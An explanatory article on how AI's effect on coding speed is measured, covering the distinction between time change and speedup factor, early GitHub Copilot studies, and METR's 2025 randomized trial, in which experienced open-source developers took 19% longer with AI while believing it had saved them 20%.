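# Developers' mistaken beliefs about how much AI speeds up their coding

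## What a coding speedup is and how it is measured

In a trial in early 2025, sixteen experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they were allowed to use artificial intelligence (AI). Just after finishing the work, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The tools have improved a lot since then, and as of late 2026 researchers argue mostly about how large the gain is. That argument is harder to follow because people use "speedup" and "productivity" for several different quantities.

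### The tools and the path of a code change

Developers use three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete proposes the next few words or lines while the developer types. Such tools date back to 2019, and GitHub Copilot brought them to a wide public in 2022. A chat tool such as ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, answers requests written in ordinary language with explanations or code. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, edits files, runs commands and corrects its own errors, working through many steps without a prompt for each one.

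Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish AI coding tools mainly by who carries out the work. A developer using autocomplete or chat still has to read the proposed text, adapt it, put it in the right place and run it. An agent does all that, leaving the developer to specify the work and check the result. Quispe and Xu date the arrival of agents on the mass market to between November 2024 and May 2025, so the METR trial, with data from February to June 2025, overlapped with that period. At Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, autocomplete had 2.5 times as many users as agents in March 2025; about a year later, agents had twice as many users as autocomplete, according to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* (2026). An estimate of AI's effect on coding is therefore hard to interpret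 without knowing its date and the kind of tool used.

A change to a shared project usually goes through the same steps, whatever tool the developer uses. The project's code sits in a repository, which keeps a history of every change. Somebody files an issue describing a bug to fix or a feature to add. A developer works on it in a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that others review before it joins the project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, reviewers comment on particular lines, automated tests run, the author revises, and somebody merges the change into the main code. Agents now open pull requests too. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports more than 456,000 pull requests by five agents within six months.

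The measured speedup can depend on when timing stops. A tool that halves the time to a first draft may leave more problems for the reviewer to find. Becker and colleagues counted the developer's own working time both before and after review. Other researchers record the time until a reviewer approves a pull request or somebody merges it. Both measures include days of waiting when nobody works on the change.

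### Time change and speedup factor

Becker and colleagues measured a *time change*, the percentage by which AI alters the time a task takes:

time change = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Many surveys and company reports instead give a *speedup factor*, which is the time without AI divided by the time with it. If a 60-minute task takes 45 minutes with AI, the time change is minus 25% and the speedup factor is 60 ÷ 45, or 1.33x. The time change equals (1 ÷ speedup factor) − 1, so a factor of 3x means the task takes one third of the time, a time change of minus 67%.

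| Time change | A 60-minute task takes | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| +19% | 71 minutes | 0.84x |
| −20% | 48 minutes | 1.25x |
| −25% | 45 minutes | 1.33x |
| −50% | 30 minutes | 2x |
| −67% | 20 minutes | 3x |
| −90% | 6 minutes | 10x |

Mixing the two causes confusion. "50% faster" can mean that a task takes half the time (2x speed) or that a developer does 50% more per hour (1.5x speed, which is only 33% less time). Becker and colleagues call a change in time a speedup, which they acknowledge is "a mild abuse of language" because the word properly refers to a rate. Sign conventions also differ. In an update on a second trial, METR (2026) reported a speedup of minus 18%, meaning that tasks took 18% less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, lists the first trial's result as minus 19%, meaning that tasks took 19% more time.

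Even when developers judge their own speedups correctly, averaging their speedup factors can show a gain when AI increased the total time. Suppose that two developers each have a task that takes 60 minutes without AI, and that with AI one takes 120 minutes and the other 30. Their speedup factors are 0.5x and 2x, which average 1.25x. But together they spent 150 minutes on work that would have taken 120 without AI, a time change of +25%.

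The *perception gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between how much developers believe AI changed their task time and the change researchers measure. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but researchers measured a 19% increase, a gap of 39 points.

### What "productivity" can mean

An accurate measurement of time does not show what was produced in that time. People use "productivity" to mean the time a fixed task takes, the amount of code written, the amount of software finished, or the value of the work. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, reserves the word for value produced divided by money spent, and treats speed as only one component of it. Researchers use the word much more loosely. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different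 measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used about five.

The amount of code developers produce is easy to count but is a poor measure of speedup. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can make code longer without making it do more, and that developers can split one pull request into several. Counting finished features is better, but Shore objects that features and bugs have no standard size.

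In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. She writes four of each a day. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still splits her day evenly, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Her speedup depends on which day's work is measured. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5x. Calculating the *value gain*, the increase in the value of what she produces, requires an assumption about what the work is worth. METR takes the square root of documents times pull requests, so producing more of only one kind adds less and less value, and the gain is 1.41x.

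We can add two assumptions that METR does not make: each pull request she writes with AI contains 50% more code than before, and the colleague who reviews her code can get through only five pull requests a day. The time per pull request has still halved, and the amount of code has tripled. Merged pull requests have risen from four to five, or 25%, and the value of the day's work has risen by about 12% (by the same formula, counting only merged work). Someone could honestly report any of these figures as AI's effect on her productivity.

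*Vibe Coding* lists records from about 10,000 developers that show 21% more tasks, 98% more pull requests and 91% more review time. The review also notes that two well-known results that seem to contradict each other, a 26% gain in one set of experiments and METR's slowdown, measure different quantities.

METR argues that, under simplifying assumptions, the value gain lies between the speedup on the tasks people used to do and the speedup on the tasks they do now, a range that widens as the tools get better. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one, the speedup is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new ones, and the value gain is 2.24x. The gap comes partly from what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Such a task would have taken days by hand, so the time saved looks enormous, but nobody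 would have spent those days on it.

One of the simplifying assumptions is that the worker knows how much AI really helps with each task and divides her time accordingly. METR concedes that people act on the speedup they perceive, and that this can upset the ordering. This happens in the extended example, where the value gain of 12% is below the 1.33x speedup on the old tasks, largely because the engineer spends an hour and a half each day on pull requests that nobody merges. A perception gap can therefore misdirect effort as well as distort survey answers.

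### The comparison a developer cannot make

A developer can measure how long a task takes with AI. To know how AI changed that time, she also needs the *counterfactual*, which here is the time the same task would have taken without AI. She never observes this, so she has to estimate it. Redoing the task by hand wouldn't tell her how long a first attempt would have taken, because she would already know the solution.

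People are *calibrated* when their estimates agree on average with what happens, so that tasks they expect to take an hour do take about an hour. In the METR trial, developers forecast how long each task would take fairly well, but they were wrong about how AI affected that time. Their forecasts had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Developers can check a forecast when they finish the task, but ordinary work doesn't show them how long the task would have taken without AI.

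A *self-report* is a person's own estimate of how much AI helped, which can't be observed directly. Surveys are cheap and reach many kinds of worker, and researchers can use them to ask about value, which can't be measured by timing tasks. But the wording matters. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value. Wittig and colleagues point out that some common questions don't separate no effect from harm. A developer who disagrees that AI has improved her productivity may mean either. A survey at the bank BNY Mellon, analysed by Chen, He and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the Commit*, has the same defect. The question was how much time GitHub Copilot saved per week, and the lowest available answer was "No time savings", so developers whom Copilot had slowed down could not report it.

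The BNY Mellon answers also show that developers can like a tool without saving much time with it. About 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour a week, and the correlation between satisfaction and reported time savings was only 0.34.

Wittig and colleagues classed 71% of perception-based results in the literature as positive, compared with 54.5% of results from objective measures. This difference is consistent with people overrating AI's help but is far from proving it, because the two groups of results come largely from different studies of different things. To measure a perception gap, researchers need to compare people's beliefs about a quantity with a measurement of that same quantity for the same people. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study with both, its own 2025 trial.

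The measurement in that study came from a *randomized trial*, an experiment in which chance decides which tasks or people get AI, so that on average the groups differ only in that. The tasks without AI then stand in for the missing counterfactual, but only for the group as a whole, and the effect on any single task stays unknown. Shore advises teams to estimate each task before chance assigns it, because somebody who expects to use AI, and believes in it, will give a lower estimate. Becker and colleagues worked in this order. Their developers self-reported their working hours, but remembering how long something took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken.

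A trial that fixes its tasks in advance also misses the gain from work that people take on only because AI exists. Agents make timing harder, since a developer may work on something else while the agent runs and then struggle to say how long either task took. Trials are also subject to *selection effects*, distortions that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Developers who hate working without AI may decline to take part, or hold back the tasks on which they expect it to help most. Both happened in METR's second trial, and METR concluded that they probably made the measured gain too small.

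Activity records, such as merged pull requests or saved transcripts of sessions with an agent, do not depend on anyone's memory and can cover thousands of people. They are also subject to selection effects. Quispe and Xu found that developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages in the month they first used Claude Code, compared with an earlier average of 0.9. But a developer who has decided to write something in an unfamiliar language may install the agent for that reason, so Quispe and Xu call their result an association.

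Records also don't show how long the work would have taken an engineer without AI, so some analysts ask an AI model to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, did this for the code of OpenAI's Codex. It treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

METR (2026), in a note that applies the method to transcripts from seven of its own staff, adds that people do not spend the whole day with an agent. Someone who codes with one for four hours at a 4x speedup and spends another four in meetings does twenty hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5x. The result also depends on whether the four hours of coding are counted before or after AI is introduced. If coding took four hours of an eight-hour day before AI, a 4x speedup cuts it to one hour, so the same day's work takes five hours and the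 overall speedup is 1.6x.

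## Early studies of AI code completion, 2022 to 2024

Most studies of AI coding tools before 2025 tested autocomplete, usually GitHub Copilot. Developers generally liked it, but the measured time savings ranged from no clear effect to more than half. Few researchers asked developers to estimate their time savings in a way that could be checked against measured times. In the best-known trial that did, developers underestimated how much time they had saved.

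### Preference without a clear time saving

In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) gave 24 people, all but one of them university students, two short Python tasks each, with a limit of 20 minutes per task. The tasks came from a set of three: deleting columns from a data file, collecting the links on a web page and drawing a chart. Each participant did one task with Copilot and the other with IntelliSense, an older tool that suggests a single word or symbol at a time.

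Completed tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense. Chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.53, meaning two equally fast tools would differ by at least this much about half the time). Participants also failed to finish five tasks with Copilot and only two with IntelliSense, so averaging only the completed tasks slightly favors Copilot. In three of the five failures, Copilot had produced wrong code and the participant got stuck debugging it.

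Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful. Seven mentioned that it could save time. Many liked having something to start from and not having to search the web, even when the suggested code was wrong. Those are reasonable grounds for preferring a tool even if it isn't faster, so the preference alone doesn't show that participants misjudged their speed. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed a modest time saving.

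Vaithilingam and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, in which 31 people used a plugin that turned written requests into code. It too found no significant difference in time or correctness, but most participants were only neutral or mildly positive about the plugin. Opinion of these tools seems to have improved before small studies could detect any time saving.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub looked for signs in usage records of how productive developers felt. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to usage records. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into one score. The best predictor of that score was the acceptance rate, the share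 of displayed suggestions that a developer accepts. The overall acceptance rate was 27%. Its correlation with the score was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt.

Ziegler and colleagues also recorded whether accepted code remained unchanged between 30 seconds and ten minutes later. They reasoned that a wrong suggestion wastes a developer's time both when she reviews it and when she deletes it. But acceptance was a better predictor of how productive developers felt than whether the code stayed unchanged. They suggest that accepted text soon becomes part of the code, and that developers no longer connect later changes to it with Copilot. If so, developers may credit Copilot for a suggestion and overlook some of the time they spend repairing it.

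The survey covered only perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues timed no tasks and had no comparison group without Copilot. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) drew a stronger conclusion from the same kind of data. It reported that Copilot users accepted 30% of suggestions on average and described this as "real productivity gains".

### The trial in which developers underestimated their gain

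The much-quoted figure of 56% faster coding comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers through the online marketplace Upwork and randomly assigned 45 to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a text request and returned the right reply, without handling real network traffic. The task was complete when the program passed twelve automated tests, which participants could see from the start. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

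Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, which is 56% less time, or a speedup of about 2.3x. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89% less time. The four slowest participants were all in the group without Copilot, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

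Afterwards, participants estimated on average that Copilot gave a 35% gain in productivity. It's unclear whether they meant 35% less time or 35% more work per hour, which would mean only 26% less time. They underestimated the measured effect either way, by 21 or 30 percentage points, whereas participants in METR's 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI. METR's trial is therefore not quite the only study to compare self-reports with measurements, although Peng and colleagues did so more roughly.

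The evidence for underestimation is weaker than it appears from the two averages. A true saving of 35%, or even 26%, is within the confidence interval, so the developers may have been about right. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration of Copilot, gave the same average estimate as the people who had just worked with it. The 35% estimate may therefore be based more on a general impression of the tool than on the experience of using it.

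*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the opposite errors in the two trials to task complexity, with AI exceeding expectations on small, well-defined tasks and falling short on complicated ones. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in the tools, the developers' experience and how well they knew the code. The developers' estimates were fairly close, at 20% less time in the METR trial and 26% or 35% less in Peng's, although the work actually took 19% more time in the METR trial and 56% less in Peng's. People may tend to give a moderately positive answer whatever happens, which would make them guess too low when AI helps a lot and too high when it doesn't help, but two trials are too few to establish this.

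### Trials inside large companies

Writing a web server from scratch is unlike most professional work. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) designed a more realistic task for 96 software engineers at Google, where the researchers also worked. The engineers started from ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code. They had to add a service that records messages from a product, update the related files and get all the tests to pass. The researchers randomly assigned half of the engineers to use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and one that writes code from a request in plain language.

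Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes for those without it. The difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison of the two groups (p = 0.038). The paper's headline figure of 21% comes from a model that also adjusts for seniority, daily hours of coding and how often the engineers used AI. That estimate was not significant (p = 0.086), and its confidence interval ran from about 40% less time to 3% more. The paper doesn't include the engineers' own estimates of their speedup, so it cannot show whether they overestimated or underestimated it.

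*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) compared Microsoft engineers' attitudes with records of their activity during ordinary work. For three weeks in the summer of 2023, 35 engineers who were new to Copilot used it, 29 were supposed to work without AI, and 42 existing users carried on as before. The engineers filled in short daily diaries and rated statements about AI tools on a five-point scale before and after the study period. Among the new users, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly.

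Butler and colleagues compared activity records from the three weeks with those from the six weeks before, then subtracted the change in the group without Copilot from the change in the group that had just received it. They found no significant effect on the number of pull requests, the amount of code changed or the time spent developing. This is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect, because about a quarter of the control group tried AI anyway and about a quarter of the group given Copilot never used it. The analysis of the amount of code changed also had a statistical power of 0.06, so it had almost no chance of detecting an effect.

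According to the paper's abstract, 84% of participants also reported positive changes in their daily work. In the results section, however, 84% is the share of positive items among the 129 that the researchers identified in written answers, and one answer could contain several items. The diaries varied a lot. One engineer wrote that Copilot's suggestions "made productivity 50% more". Another found that Copilot had filled in an identifier wrongly, felt they could no longer rely on it, and concluded that "it won't really save me time". Nobody timed either engineer's work with and without AI, so neither claim can be checked.

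### Counting output in ordinary work

Larger field studies avoided artificial tasks by counting what developers produced at work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments from 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly selected developers access to Copilot before the others. According to MIT Sloan, the companies designed and ran the experiments, and the researchers analysed the data.

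Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased weekly pull requests by 26%. Commits, the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by 14%, and builds, in which a developer compiles the code, rose by 38%. The standard error on the 26% was 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%. The estimate is imprecise partly because many developers ignored the offer to use Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and the researchers had to adjust statistically for those who never used it.

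If developers work the same hours and their pull requests stay the same size, completing 26% more pull requests means spending 21% less time on each. This happens to match Google's adjusted figure, but both estimates are imprecise, and AI may change the size of pull requests.

Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, studied programmers at the Chinese company Ant Group after it introduced the assistant CodeFuse in September 2023. They paired users with comparable employees whose teams had not heard of it. The users wrote 55% more lines of code, according to Finextra's *BIS field study show AI use can boost productivity among programmers*, and CodeFuse itself generated about a third of the increase. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure here because the tool itself produces them. Pairing also leaves more room for selection effects than random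 assignment does.

### Why these studies left the question open

Becker and colleagues divide the earlier research into studies that used artificial tasks and studies whose outcome measure was not fixed in advance. Their comparison includes the following four studies.

| Study | Result | Real work tasks | Experienced developers on familiar code | Outcome fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 56% less time | No | No | Yes |
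| Paradis and colleagues | 21% less time | No | No | Yes |
| Cui and colleagues | 26% more pull requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | 55% more lines of code | Yes | Yes | No |

When everyone does the same artificial task, researchers can compare times precisely, but the results are hard to apply to other work. Becker and colleagues object that writing a basic web server is unlike most software work, and that the AI model's training data probably contains many similar examples, which may favour AI over the human programmer. A small, self-contained task also requires little knowledge of an existing project. Paradis and colleagues made their task harder and more typical, but they acknowledge that real work often has no obvious or definitive solution. Their engineers were also new to the code, unlike maintainers of a long-lived project, who already know where things are and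 why.

Field studies use real work but don't hold the amount of work constant, so wordier code or smaller pull requests can look like higher productivity. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's conventions keep the scope of a pull request fairly stable over time. That is a reasonable assumption for autocomplete in 2022 and 2023, but still an assumption. Lines of code are easier to inflate. In the 2025 METR trial, tasks done with AI contained 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, even though they took longer, so counting lines would have shown a gain. Some of the extra code may have been useful, but the line count alone can't show whether developers got more done.

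The early studies also disagreed about who benefits most. Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both found larger gains among less experienced developers. At Google, senior engineers appeared to gain more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes later research in which experienced programmers accounted for all the gains up to the end of 2024. Average results for freelancers or newcomers to a codebase were therefore a poor guide to how AI would affect experts on their own projects.

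### What people expected at the start of 2025

AI-assisted coding in the United States rose from around 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024, according to research from Utrecht University. In the same research, AI had raised programmers' productivity by an estimated 3.6% by the end of that period, far less than the headline results from the trials.

None of the trials described here had found a significant slowdown. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), which reviews earlier user surveys, found that productivity was the benefit users perceived most often. AI was usually expected to save substantial time, with the amount depending on the task. When METR asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result of its 2025 trial, they expected AI to cut task time by just under 40%, about halfway between the Google estimate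 and Peng's.

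## The METR trial of 2025

Each of the four earlier studies compared above either gave developers artificial tasks or counted output that AI could inflate. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by timing expert developers on real work that they had chosen and described before they knew whether they could use AI for it.

### How the trial worked

The sixteen developers were all regular contributors to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. In a talk about the trial, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) said they ranked about third on average among their project's contributors. The projects included the main Haskell compiler and scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. They were on average ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for accepting changes.

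Each developer first listed issues that they wanted to work on anyway, splitting large ones into pieces of about two hours where possible. They then forecast how long each issue would take without AI and how long it would take with it. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on that issue. A developer who already knew the result of the toss might have described a bigger task. METR used a different method of random assignment for 25 early tasks, but leaving those out barely changes the result of the trial.

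When the coin toss allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise they had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, though they could still use a search engine. METR gave them Cursor Pro, the paid version of the Cursor editor, and trained them in a half-hour call until they could ask its agent for a change, accept it and undo it. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best for coding at the time. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks with AI, so the trial tested an early kind of agent as well as chat and autocomplete.

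Developers did the tasks in whatever order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They sent each change through the project's normal review and reported their own working time. METR paid them $150 an hour and decided against a bonus for each finished task, because a bonus could have encouraged them to split up their work or lower their standards. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

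### From raw times to an estimate

The trial compared how long developers took when they were allowed to use AI with how long they took when they were not. They usually used AI when allowed, but in about 16% of the recordings that METR checked, they never prompted a model.

The simplest estimate, the ratio of the two groups' average times, is that tasks took 34% longer with AI. But random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for tasks in the other group. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it still makes AI look worse than it was.

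To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression, an equation that separates the influence of AI from that of difficulty:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. ε covers everything else that affected the time. The regression fits α, β and δ to the data. In effect, it compares times with and without AI for tasks that developers had expected to take equally long. Because the regression uses logarithms, e^β − 1 gives the proportional change in time when AI is allowed. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to the reported 19% increase.

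Developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so adjusting for them cannot hide a real effect of AI. The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in working time comes from some tasks being bigger than others.

By a rough calculation, task difficulty accounts for most of the drop from the raw 34% slowdown to 19%. The tasks with AI were about 9% harder by the developers' own forecasts, and 1.34 divided by 1.09 is about 1.23, a 23% slowdown. The rest of the drop probably comes from the logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long tasks.

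To convert the regression's β into a change in average time, e^β − 1, Becker and colleagues have to assume that AI doesn't alter how widely times scatter around the prediction. If AI makes some tasks quick and a few extremely slow, the average time rises by more than this formula gives. Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect in four other ways, including the simple ratio, and found a slowdown each time.

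### Forecasts, memories and measurements

The 95% confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39% more time. Everyone METR asked had expected tasks to take less time with AI. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes 120 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Time change | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
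| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The developer expects AI to save her 29 minutes and later believes it saved 24. It actually added 23 minutes, so she remembers the task as taking 47 minutes less than it did.

The experts were even further off, although METR had described the design and the projects to them and offered money for accurate predictions. The developers' later estimate came from an exit survey, in which each gave a single speedup factor for all their tasks together. Exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers were recalling work they had finished weeks earlier.

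The evidence that developers misjudged AI is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. If the true effect were at the bottom of the interval, the 120-minute task would take only 122 minutes with AI, but the developer's memory of 96 minutes would still be 26 minutes too low. METR (2025), in a note on how it presents its research, agrees that the misjudgement is the more robust finding and the one more likely to hold elsewhere. METR considered a chart title about developers overestimating their speedup, but chose one about the slowdown because it trusted the measurement and thought "overestimate" would understate what it had found.

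### What developers could predict

Developers misjudged AI even though their forecasts correlated with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. This is possible because a correlation stays the same if every forecast is too low by the same proportion. If a developer forecasts 30, 60 and 90 minutes for three tasks that take 47, 94 and 141, the correlation is perfect, even though each forecast is about a third too low.

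Developers slightly overestimated how long their tasks without AI would take, as Mowshowitz (2025) points out in *On METR's AI Coding RCT*. They underestimated only when they could use AI, so general optimism about deadlines doesn't explain the error.

The developers could roughly rank tasks by how much AI would help, but they overestimated the time savings at every level. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings (at least 33%), and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. If developers had used AI only for the tasks on which they expected it to save the most time, they might have worked about as fast as without it.

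AI slowed about three quarters of the developers. Mowshowitz reports that the developer who gained most, Quentin Anthony, was 38% faster with AI. The developers completed an average of only about 15 tasks each, so the individual results are very uncertain.

### Where the time went

To find out where the extra time went, METR paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of all the developers' working time. They labelled what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories such as reading code, writing tests and waiting for AI. METR discarded recordings that had technical faults, showed forbidden use of AI or did not match the reported time in length, which left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours.

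With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some more writing prompts. On the 143-minute task, that would be 13 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and six of waiting. They also spent a larger share of their time idle, with nothing happening on the screen.

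Because tasks took longer with AI, an equal share of the time means more minutes. Newman (2025) accounts for this in *Not So Fast*, an analysis written with comments from the trial's authors. He finds that developers spent about as many minutes testing and debugging as they did without AI, and considerably more idle. They saved some time on research and writing code, but spent more than that on prompting, waiting and reviewing. Often a developer would prompt the AI, read the result, reject it and try again, sometimes for several rounds, before writing the code by hand.

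The labelled recordings are a better guide to ordinary tasks than to the worst slowdowns. METR labelled short recordings first to save money, and Newman notes that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing. Developers may have spent the extra time on those tasks differently from what the labelled recordings suggest.

### Possible causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown. Some concern the tools or the projects, and others are possible flaws in the experiment. They found evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not decide about the other ten.

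| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the code; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; the order of tasks; who agreed to take part; preferring ease to speed; poorer first drafts; unskilled use of AI; waiting for AI; not getting the best out of the models |
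| Probably did not contribute (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the statistical method; outdated models |

Developers didn't have to use AI, so they could have stopped if they noticed it slowing them down. Becker and colleagues infer that over-optimism kept them using it, because they wrongly believed it was helping. That is plausible, but the only evidence they give is that developers held this mistaken belief. They do not show that the more optimistic developers lost more time. Across tasks, the slowdown was smallest where developers were most optimistic, presumably because they had good reason to be.

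**Familiarity with the code.** For the second half of the tasks, developers also rated how much experience they had with that type of work. AI slowed them more on familiar types of task, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Becker's explanation is that when an expert already knows the solution and only has to type it, describing it to an AI adds work. AI has more to offer on unfamiliar work. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in saving or sharing code) for the first time thought that AI had saved three hours, but the trial gives reason to distrust such self-reports.

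The evidence that AI helps less on large and complex projects comes mainly from the developers' comments. One said that AI made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which took time to find and remove. Another blamed similar failures on the size of the file the AI was editing. Becker and colleagues add that earlier trials that found a speedup used much smaller pieces of software, but those trials also differed in many other ways.

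The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often made major changes. Three quarters read every line. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and did it by hand.

A tool that often works can still save no time. Suppose a change takes 60 minutes to write by hand, while prompting the AI and checking its answer take 25. If the answer is usable 40% of the time, and the developer writes the code herself whenever it isn't, she spends an average of 25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes. At a success rate of 80%, the average falls to 37 minutes, but prompting and checking still take 25 of those because she has to check every answer to find the bad ones. Becker suggests that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers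 could accept its work without much checking. He offers this as a possible explanation, and the trial did not measure such a threshold.

**Unwritten knowledge.** Long-standing contributors know things about a project that nobody has written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving older versions, and found such knowledge very hard to convey to the model. Another compared AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place. Becker adds that handing one part of a job to AI can make the next part harder, because a developer who needs to understand the first part to do the second must study what the AI did. It may then be quicker to do both parts herself.

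These five causes overlap a good deal. A large, old project contains more unwritten knowledge, which makes AI output less reliable and the expert's knowledge more valuable. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, and call this part of their analysis speculative. The evidence on familiarity is the most useful because it comes from comparing tasks within the trial. The evidence on project size and unwritten knowledge comes mostly from what developers told them.

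It is unclear whether developers gave up some speed for comfort. Some found work with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended. AI may also have slowed developers by leading them to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, which weakly suggests this, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Developers who said that AI had widened their tasks also slowed down less than those who said it had not, the opposite of what we would expect if the extra work caused the slowdown.

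### Objections to the slowdown

Sixteen developers are a small sample, but the trial compared 246 tasks, with AI either allowed or forbidden at random for each. Developers generally did both kinds of task, so differences in skill between them largely cancel out. Tasks by the same person may resemble one another, though, in which case they contain less information than 246 independent tasks would. Becker and colleagues tried several methods that allow for this. Most gave similar confidence intervals, but one gave a somewhat wider one. The main interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, so it would not have to widen much to include no effect. Becker accepts that a small study should change people's minds only modestly.

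Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to the trial's statistical analysis. The regression treats the unexplained part of each task's time as independent of the others, but developers chose the order of their tasks, so one task could affect the next. Someone might be tired by the fourth task of the day, or better at using Cursor by the eighth. The regression also uses a single figure for AI's effect on all developers. Recht concludes that the experiment cannot support a precise estimate of the speedup or its margin of error.

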